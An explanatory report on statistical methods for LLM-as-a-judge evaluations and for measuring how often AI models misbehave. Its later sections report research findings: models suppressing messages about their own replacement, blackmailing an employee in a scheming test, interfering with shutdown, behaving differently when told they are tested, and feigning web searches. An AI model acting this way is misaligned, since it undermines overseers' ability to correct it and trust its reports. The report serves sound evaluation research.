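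In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration sample*, a set of responses that both humans and the judge have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty by using the delta method, which approximates the error in a result by multiplying the error in each input by the formula's slope for that input. The slopes are

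- 1/(Se + Sp − 1) for the observed rate,
- (1 − π)/(Se + Sp − 1) for specificity,
- −π/(Se + Sp − 1) for sensitivity.

With L₁ human-labeled refusals and L₀ human-labeled non-refusals, squaring each slope, multiplying by the variance of its input and adding the results gives

Var(π̂) = [Var(q̂) + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/L₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/L₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

The table applies this to the example of 1,000 responses, with 100 labeled refusals and 100 labeled non-refusals. The last column uses the larger variance from the design with 50 prompts and 20 responses per prompt.

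| Source of variance (squared points) | 1,000 independent responses | 50 prompts × 20 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 1.2 | 13.1 |
| Estimated specificity | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Estimated sensitivity | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Total | 7.1 | 18.9 |
| Standard error | 2.7 points | 4.4 points |

With independent responses, most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 labeled non-refusals. The standard error would still be 2.4 points even with unlimited prompts. Labeling more non-refusals and fewer refusals would therefore help. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels gives 173 non-refusals and 27 refusals here, which would lower the standard error from 2.7 to 2.2 points.

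A corrected rate of zero is just as uncertain. If the observed rate is 5% and responses are independent, the corrected rate still has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the true rate could be about 5%.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The tester has humans label a random sample of the responses and subtracts the judge's average error in that sample:

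π̂ = q̂ − average of (judge's label − human label)

If the judge labels 21 of 200 responses as refusals and humans label only 12, the judge overestimates the refusal rate by 4.5 percentage points on average. Subtracting that error from a judged rate of 10% on the other responses gives a corrected rate of 5.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

π̂ = h̄ + λ(q̂ − q̂_L)

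Here h̄ is the labeled sample's refusal rate according to humans, q̂_L is the same sample's rate according to the judge, and λ is a weight the tester chooses to minimize the variance. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best weight does better still. Their formulas give these standard errors for the example judge, with 1,000 judged responses and 200 others that humans have also labeled, all independent:

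| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.2 points |
| Ordinary PPI | 1.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.7 points |
| PPI++ | 1.3 points |

Two of the corrections give worse estimates than discarding the judge's labels would. A judge that is right about 95% of the time can still add more noise than information when refusals are uncommon.

The gain from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. With unlimited judged responses, a squared correlation of 0.4 reduces the required number of human labels by 40%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge only if its squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The example judge's squared correlation is 0.44 when the true rate is 5.9% but only 0.13 when the rate is 1%, even though its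 sensitivity and specificity are the same.

Arawjo also warns that a judge's close agreement with humans does not justify analyzing its raw scores. In simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false finding peaked when agreement was "almost perfect" by many common measures. For yes/no labels, the risk was smaller but remained. Even a small bias can mislead a tester when the judged sample is large, because the error bar is then narrow.

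### Coverage and width on real data

Lee et al. and Chen et al. both tested their correction methods on Chatbot Arena, using human votes as the correct answers. They estimated how often people preferred one model's response to another's, giving each method only 10% of the votes.

| Study | Method | Nominal coverage | Actual coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Rogan–Gladen | 95% | 95% to 99% | 18 to 27 points |
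| Chen and colleagues | Rogan–Gladen | 90% | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary PPI | 90% | Slightly over 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Chen and colleagues | PPI++ | 90% | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

Uncorrected intervals were unreliable in both studies. In some of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, they never contained the true preference rate.

The very wide Rogan–Gladen intervals come largely from weak judges. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges to compare Claude Opus 4 with three similarly strong models. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1. The formula divides by the amount above 1, so a sum of 1.14 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about seven. Lee and colleagues compared models from 2023 whose quality varied widely, which probably made the judge's task easier.

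Even the best of these corrections may have been little better than using the human votes alone. Chen and colleagues' calibration samples contained only 41 to 49 human votes. By a rough calculation, an interval from just those votes would be about 25 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Rogan–Gladen. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. They also calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 and judged responses are unlimited, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone only for true rates between about 6% and 94%. With both at 0.90, the range is 17% to 83%. Many refusal and misbehavior rates fall below these ranges.

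### Labels from a different set of responses

If the true refusal rate is 5.9%, a tester would have to label about 1,700 random responses, more than the test contains, to find 100 refusals. Using an existing set of labeled responses instead would make each correction rely on an assumption that may be false.

PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets. If half the existing set is refusals, the example judge's average error there is −2.5 points, because it misses more refusals than it falsely flags. PPI would raise the observed 10% to 12.5%, further from the true 5.9%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 5.9%, because it uses only the judge's separate error rates for refusals and non-refusals. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the true rate was 50% in the test set and between 25% and 75% in the calibration sample.

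Rogan–Gladen instead assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, which is doubtful if responses in one set look different from those in the other. The labeled refusals might be blunt, such as "I can't help with that", while the tested model refuses by politely changing the subject. If the judge recognizes only 60% of these subtler refusals, the observed rate falls to 8.2% and the "corrected" rate to 3.8%.

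*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites findings that minor changes in style can substantially increase the share of harmful responses that safety judges miss. It also cites evidence that judges' confidence becomes less reliable on jailbreak attacks and on responses from unfamiliar models. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures judges' false-negative and false-positive rates separately for each response style.

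Using a random sample of the test's own responses avoids both assumptions. Either correction will then give the right average in large samples, however the judge's errors vary.

### Judge errors that vary by wording, model or category

Correcting the average rate for judge errors does not correct the differences between the templates being averaged. Suppose a judge often mistakes role-played hesitation for refusal, so its specificity is 0.99 for a plain template and 0.91 for a role-play template, while its sensitivity is 0.90 for both.

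| | Plain template | Role-play template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 5.0% | 13.0% | 8.0 points |
| Corrected with the average specificity of 0.95 | 0% | 9.4% | 9.4 points |
| Corrected separately | 4.5% | 4.9% | 0.4 points |

Both corrections give an overall rate of 4.7%. But using the average specificity makes the template's apparent effect larger, even though nearly all of that effect is judge error. A tester who used those figures to estimate the variance between templates would mistake the judge's inconsistency for differences in the model's behavior.

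The same problem can make two models appear to differ when they don't. If both models truly refuse 10% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second, correcting both with the first model's figures gives estimates of 10% and 15.3%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, was close to guessing when it graded Gemma's answers.

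| Method | Estimated difference (Gemma minus Qwen) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one calibration sample for both models more than doubled the raw error. PPI++ did rank the models correctly, but its interval also excluded the true difference.

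Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's index (Se + Sp − 1) for each model and checking the difference before sharing calibration labels between models. In biology, the index was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing labels. But a shared correction can be wrong even when the models pass this check. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in the index included zero, and the models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

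Harm categories raise the same issue. *PandaGuard* (2025) reports that judges of jailbreak attempts show category-specific patterns. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and combining the results, which is sound but needs many labels. Ten categories with 200 labels each would require 2,000 labels.

A statistical model can share information between groups. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes a Bayesian regression that predicts each label from several factors, including whether a human or a language model assigned it. That factor's coefficient estimates the judge's bias alongside the main result. A tester could let the coefficient vary by template or harm category, using partial pooling for categories with few labels. The result would then depend on the assumption that the judge's bias is similar across categories, which is doubtful when one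 category behaves unusually.

### Rare behavior and silent judges

False alarms can outnumber real cases when a behavior is rare. If 1% of 1,000 responses show misbehavior, the example judge will find about 9 of the 10 real cases and raise about 50 false alarms. With 100 labeled non-cases, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.7 points, far too large to measure a 1% rate. Reducing the part of that error that comes from estimating specificity to 0.5 points would take about 2,600 labeled non-cases.

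A perfect score on a small calibration sample can also be misleading. If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 non-cases, its estimated specificity is 100% with a standard error of zero, but its true specificity could still be 97%. An observed rate of 2% could then be entirely false alarms. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each group before calculating the interval.

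Having humans check every response that the judge flags often takes less work. In this example, checking about 59 responses would remove the false alarms, leaving only missed cases as a source of judge error. If humans then checked 200 random unflagged responses and found no misbehavior, up to about 1.5% of the 941 unflagged responses could still be missed cases (a one-sided 95% bound). That would add 14 cases to the 9 already found, so the rate in this test could be as high as 2.3%.

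If a judge never reports a problem, no formula can recover the rate from its output. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, an automated check passed all of them, but human review confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whenever the observed rate is zero. PPI handles this case better because the judge's output drops out of the formula, leaving the rate from the human labels.

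The language model in this system did notice problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the pass/fail check did not use its notes or scores. Of 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents, 113 came with a failing score for "brand voice", because the scoring form had no suitable category. Adding that category and making the check use the model's output would help more than any statistical correction.

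For systems that report some problems, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an observed rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They assume a value for the specificity and take the sensitivity from recurring patterns of defects, not single responses, so their calculation shows only that the undercount could be large.

### When human labelers disagree

Every correction in this section moves the estimate toward the rate that the human labelers would report, so their mistakes carry over into the corrected rate. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. The two labelers agreed on 72 (Cohen's kappa of 0.61), but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. The target defect rate would be 19% if a judge were calibrated to the first person and 11% if it were calibrated to the second.

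In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a defect. Discussion or a third reviewer can improve the labels in these cases. Other disagreements have no correct answer, such as whether a response that gives general advice but omits the requested steps counts as a refusal. Lee and colleagues assume that labelers agree or have a fixed rule for settling disputes. They note that otherwise the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments.

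A practical target is the average rate over a stated group of labelers. The tester has several people label the same sample and includes the variation between them in the error bar. If individual labelers' rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, this variation contributes 1.7 points to the standard error with three labelers, regardless of how many responses each one reads.

### Choosing which responses to label

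Some statistics used to assess a judge's reliability without human labels can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the material it scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against lists of ten required points. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's labels and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. Comparison with the correct labels showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

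Judge errors also cluster. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist points produced 25 of the 85 errors, and Zhu clusters the intervals for the error rates by question. For a refusal test with 50 prompts, labeling four random responses from every prompt is therefore better than labeling all 20 responses from ten prompts.

The tester can use fewer labels by checking a larger share of the flagged responses, but must then weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and humans label all 100 plus a random 100 of the other 900. Counting every label equally would give the example judge a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of about 68%, and Rogan–Gladen would then estimate a refusal rate of −33%. Giving each labeled unflagged response a weight of nine restores the correct figures of 90% and 95%. With independent responses, this design has a standard error of about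 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for PPI++ with 200 random labels.

The cluster bootstrap can include all of this uncertainty if the tester keeps each prompt's judged responses and human labels together when resampling. The tester then recalculates the judge's error rates, the observed rate and the corrected rate in every resample. A prompt with many false alarms raises both the observed rate and the judge's estimated error rate, so the correction cancels much of the effect. Resampling the judged responses and human labels separately would lose that cancellation.

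If the calibration sample comes from different prompts, the tester should resample the two sets separately within each round and then combine them, as Fiedler does.

Sensitivity is undefined when a resample contains no human-labeled refusals, and the tester should report how often this happens. PPI avoids this problem but still needs enough labels. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

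### Averaging several judges

The choice of judge was the largest source of variance in Messing's analysis of AILuminate, and using a panel of judges can reduce that variance. But if judge j's bias is b + g_j, where b is the bias that all the judges share and g_j is that judge's own, averaging over many judges shrinks the g_j part toward zero and leaves b unchanged. Disagreement between the judges can't be used to estimate b either.

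If three judges each raise false alarms on 5% of non-refusals and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises false alarms on only 0.7%. But if all three wrongly flag the same 4% of non-refusals and their remaining errors are independent, the majority vote's false alarm rate is about 4.0%, barely better than a single judge's 5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labeled. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. Applying the design effect to judges instead of responses, the nine models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

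The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so judges' errors may overlap less on plain refusals. But other studies also found shared errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using judges from different model families did not make their errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers raised overlapping criticisms 21% of the time,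 compared with 3% for human reviewers.

Panels are more useful against system-by-judge variance, the differences in which models each judge favors, which more items cannot reduce. *Ask Which, Not How Good* expresses the resulting limit as a ceiling on reliability, the share of the variance in models' scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can't exceed

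σ²(system)/[σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

The estimated ceiling for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, was 0.60 with nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with six current judges. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions would take five of the current judges. A single current judge would fall just short of 0.8 with any number of questions.

These judges rated each response from 0 to 5, which leaves a lot of room for personal standards. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, the ceiling rose to 0.99, though a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. A clear yes/no definition of refusal may also leave less room for disagreement than a quality score, but the study did not test one.

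Judges can share a bias even when the ceiling is high, because judges that all make the same mistakes add no system-by-judge variance. A tester who uses a panel should therefore treat its majority vote as a single judge and calibrate it against human labels. Averaging may reduce how many labels the tester needs if it raises the correlation with human judgments, but some are still necessary.

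## Absolute rates or the effects of changing the prompt

Even with perfect labels, a misbehavior rate depends on which prompts the tester wrote, and researchers who study misbehavior often write prompts to provoke it. Some therefore report how the rate changes when they vary one feature of the prompt. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at UK AISI in *Propensity Inference*, collecting 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, which they call environments. A judge model looked for *unsanctioned behavior*, in which an AI acts on its own against norms or people's intentions. In one environment, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

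### The case against absolute rates

The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behavior. The researchers revised them, occasionally about a dozen times, until some appeared, so the final rates partly reflect how long they kept trying.

An overall rate also depends on how much weight each environment gets. GPT-5 showed unsanctioned behavior in 678 of 7,557 runs, or 9%, but all of them came from one environment, where the model should have flagged an incorrect automated decision. Weighting the 11 environments equally gives 2.7%. Adding ten environments in which GPT-5 never shows this behavior would lower that to 1.4%. A company can use its logs to set the weights for ordinary requests, but the logs probably contain few cases of an AI reading about its own replacement.

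Even a well-defined rate doesn't identify the cause of a behavior. A model that interferes with its own shutdown in a scenario designed to elicit that behavior may have a general tendency toward self-preservation, or it may be so easy to manipulate that a carefully crafted prompt could get it to do almost anything. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that a tester can better distinguish these explanations by removing the threat and keeping the rest of the scenario. Comparing the two versions cancels out much of what is peculiar to the scenario, as in a paired comparison of two models.

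Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, made a related criticism of research on *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. In one well-known test, a model blackmailed an employee, but the scenario blocked the model's other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that we can learn relatively little from such results about how common the behavior would be in the real world. They ask for control conditions and systematic measurement of prevalence, so their criticism applies to rates from contrived scenarios, not to rates in general.

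### Twelve features varied at random

Järviniemi and colleagues chose 12 features of the environment, called factors, and drew a value for each at random in every run. Six are *strategic*, meaning they affect whether misbehavior would help an AI pursue its goals. The other six, which include instructions and the date of the scenario, are non-strategic. The table shows half of the factors.

| Factor | Group | Planned share of runs |
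|---|---|---|
| The system prompt gives the AI a goal | Strategic | 89% |
| The AI's goal conflicts with people's goals | Strategic | 75% |
| The AI faces replacement | Strategic | 50% |
| A person will apparently review the AI's actions | Strategic | 25% |
| Instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions | Non-strategic | 15% |
| Instruction to consult people | Non-strategic | 10% |

This is a *randomized factorial design*. The 12 factors have about 7.4 million possible combinations, far too many to run. But because the draws are independent, runs with and without a goal conflict have the same mix of the other 11 factors, apart from chance. The difference in behavior between the two groups therefore estimates the average effect of the conflict. Each run also contributes to the estimates for all the other factors, so the researchers don't need 12 separate experiments. (A few factors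 did not fit some environments, and the researchers left them out there.)

### Why 1% to 2% can equal 33% to 50%

To measure the effects, the researchers used HiBayES to fit a Bayesian logistic regression:

log[p/(1 − p)] = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behavior, b is the baseline for one model in one environment, and c₁(F₁) is the contribution of the first factor's value. The odds of a behavior are p/(1 − p), and an *odds ratio* is the odds after a change divided by the odds before it. Adding c to the log-odds multiplies the odds by eᶜ, whatever the starting rate.

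| Change in rate | Difference | Odds before | Odds after | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 33% to 50% | 17 points | 0.49 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 points | 24 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 1% to 5% | 4 points | 0.010 | 0.053 | 5.2 |
| 50% to 54% | 4 points | 1.0 | 1.17 | 1.2 |

The odds ratio treats a rise from 1% to 2%, which doubles the share of runs with the behavior, as equal in size to a rise from 96% to 98%, which halves the share without it. It also lets a tester compare a factor's effect in an environment where misbehavior is rare with its effect in one where it is common.

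### Strategic and non-strategic factors

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted the regression four times: with the strategic factors, with the non-strategic factors, with all 12 and with none. If L is the log-likelihood, which measures how well each fit predicts the outcomes, the strategic share is

[(L_strategic − L_none) + (L_all − L_non-strategic)] / [2(L_all − L_none)]

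The strategic factors' share is the average of what they add on their own and what they add once the other factors are in the regression. Across the 17 models with enough data, the share averaged slightly over half and was mostly between 30% and 70%. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

That split is hard to interpret. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that other factors could have given a different split. The split also depends on the share of runs planned for each setting of a factor, because a factor explains more when it varies more. If half the runs had included a stated goal, instead of 89%, that factor could have explained roughly two and a half times as much with the same odds ratio.

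The individual effects are more informative. Giving the AI a goal and creating a goal conflict each raised the odds of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on the models' capability. When either factor clearly affected one model in one environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions to avoid misaligned actions or to consult people also had large effects. Whether the misbehavior would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. But the prompts often conveyed this factor subtly, while they discussed goal conflicts over several paragraphs.

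### Prompts tuned until misbehavior appears

Selecting prompts can also bias estimates of a change. *Circular analysis* means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for scientists, explains that this lets noise inflate the result.

For example, a tester might write 20 versions of a scenario in which the AI is threatened with replacement, collect 10 responses to each and keep the version with the most misbehavior. If the true rate is 5% for every version, the one the tester keeps will show a rate of about 21% on average. The tester then removes the threat from that version, collects new responses and finds a rate of about 5%, so the threat seems to have quadrupled the rate even though it had no effect.

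Collecting new responses to the winning version would correct the 21%, but another bias can remain. Some versions do cause more misbehavior than others, often because of details that happen to work with that exact text. Suppose the true rates with and without the threat both average 5% across versions, with the same spread and a correlation of 0.6. If the tester picks a version with a true rate of 30% with the threat, its expected rate without the threat is 5 + 0.6 × 25, or 20%. This ten-point drop is *regression to the mean*. It occurs because the tester selected the version with the threat in place, and collecting more responses won't remove it.

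As a precaution while rewriting their environments, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of factors, not just the combination most likely to cause misbehavior. They looked for changes that raised the average rate. They also preregistered the study, which limits their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

These precautions reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. A random combination included a stated goal 89% of the time and a goal conflict 75% of the time, so the rewriting mostly favored text that worked with both. The researchers acknowledge that this could make the rates without those features too low, though they don't consider it a major limitation. The estimates for stated goals and goal conflict, the two largest strategic effects, are among those this bias could affect most. Measuring the effects again in new,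 untuned environments would be a stronger safeguard.

Selection matters much less when the aim is only to show that a failure can happen. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the UK AISI team, argues that the blackmail results are strong evidence against the claim that current safety training reliably prevents egregious misbehavior, but that they do not show why the models misbehaved.

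### Telling models that they are being tested

The effect of changing a single sentence in a prompt can be informative even when the absolute numbers mean little. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (September 2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as each either low or high. Chupilkin ran all 32 combinations ten times per model, with and without an opening sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

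That sentence lowered the mean score from 20.72 to 7.29. The drop of 13.43 points shows that the models' answers depend on whether they are told about a test, but the score of 20.72 doesn't measure how often a model would recommend war in practice. All 20 scores fell, by between 5.4 and 26.8 points. Clustering by model gives the mean drop a standard error of 1.33 points and a 95% interval of 10.65 to 16.20. Treating all 12,800 answers as independent would reduce the standard error to about 0.28.

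The wider interval accounts for differences between models but not for the choice of sentence or scenario. All 32 combinations use the same template, and a subtler hint about testing could have a much smaller effect. Chupilkin also notes that the 20 models were not a random sample.

The sentence also changed the effects of the other features. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. Measurements of how features change the answer can therefore also depend on whether the models are told about a test.

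### Why release decisions still need rates

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the model will misbehave, and an odds ratio alone doesn't show this. An odds ratio of 2 could mean that misbehavior rises from 1 to 2 cases per million conversations, or from 333,000 to 500,000. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects. It notes that relative effects tend to be more stable across populations but can make an effect on a rare outcome look more important than it is.

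Readers also often mistake odds ratios for ratios of rates. UK AISI describes an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate, which is accurate for rare behavior. But if the rate starts at 50%, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises it only to 60%. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, a review of medical trials, gives an example where the odds ratio is 8.0 but the risk only doubles, as it would if it rose from 43% to 86%.

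When a behavior never occurs, researchers may not be able to calculate a usable odds ratio. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomized test of cheating by AI agents, several models always or never cheated, so the analysis needed a special form of logistic regression. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no unsanctioned behavior in nine of Järviniemi and colleagues' 11 environments. This result is useful before a release, but those nine environments provide almost no information about which factors affect the model's behavior.

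False alarms from the judge also make relative effects look smaller. If misbehavior doubles from 1% to 2% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured rate rises from 5.9% to 6.7%. The measured odds ratio is about 1.2, compared with a true odds ratio of 2.0.

A better way to estimate absolute rates is to start from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response and used the resulting misbehavior rates as forecasts. They also made forecasts from prompts selected because they had caused misbehavior before. For types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, forecasts from the ordinary conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Forecasts from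 the selected prompts did so 54% of the time, so comparing models on the same selected prompts was little better than chance.

The forecasts of absolute rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce. Very rare failures are a harder problem, because a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

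Relative effects can help estimate the overall rate if the tester also knows how common each feature is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations without a certain feature, and the feature multiplies the odds by 10. If the feature appears in 1% of conversations, the overall rate is 0.11%. If it appears in half of them, the rate is 0.55%. In an Alignment Forum summary of tests for scheming by AI agents, Elstner reports that adversarially written instructions could produce high rates of scheming, but instructions from real products rarely did. Testers can therefore learn little about ordinary use from the large effect of the adversarial instructions.

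### Effects vary between scenarios too

A factor's effect can depend on the environment almost as much as a rate does. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their analysis without four environments where the supposedly unsanctioned behavior might have been reasonable. For the more capable half of the models, the effects of stated goals and goal conflict became much smaller.

Much of the original effect came from an environment in which a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. This may be sensible caution rather than misalignment.

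The pooled regression gives each factor a single effect across all environments, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing those environments. The 11 environments are variations on only six scenarios. If a factor's effect on the log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.8 across scenarios, six scenarios give a standard error of at least 0.33. With a t distribution, an estimated odds ratio of 1.5 would then have a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 3.5.

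Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model in which each factor's effect varies between environments. They did not use one because a precise estimate would have required many more environments than they could build. Part of the difficulty was finding scenarios in which all 12 factors made sense. A tester interested in only one or two factors could use many more scenarios and set some aside to check whether the estimated effects predict behavior in them.
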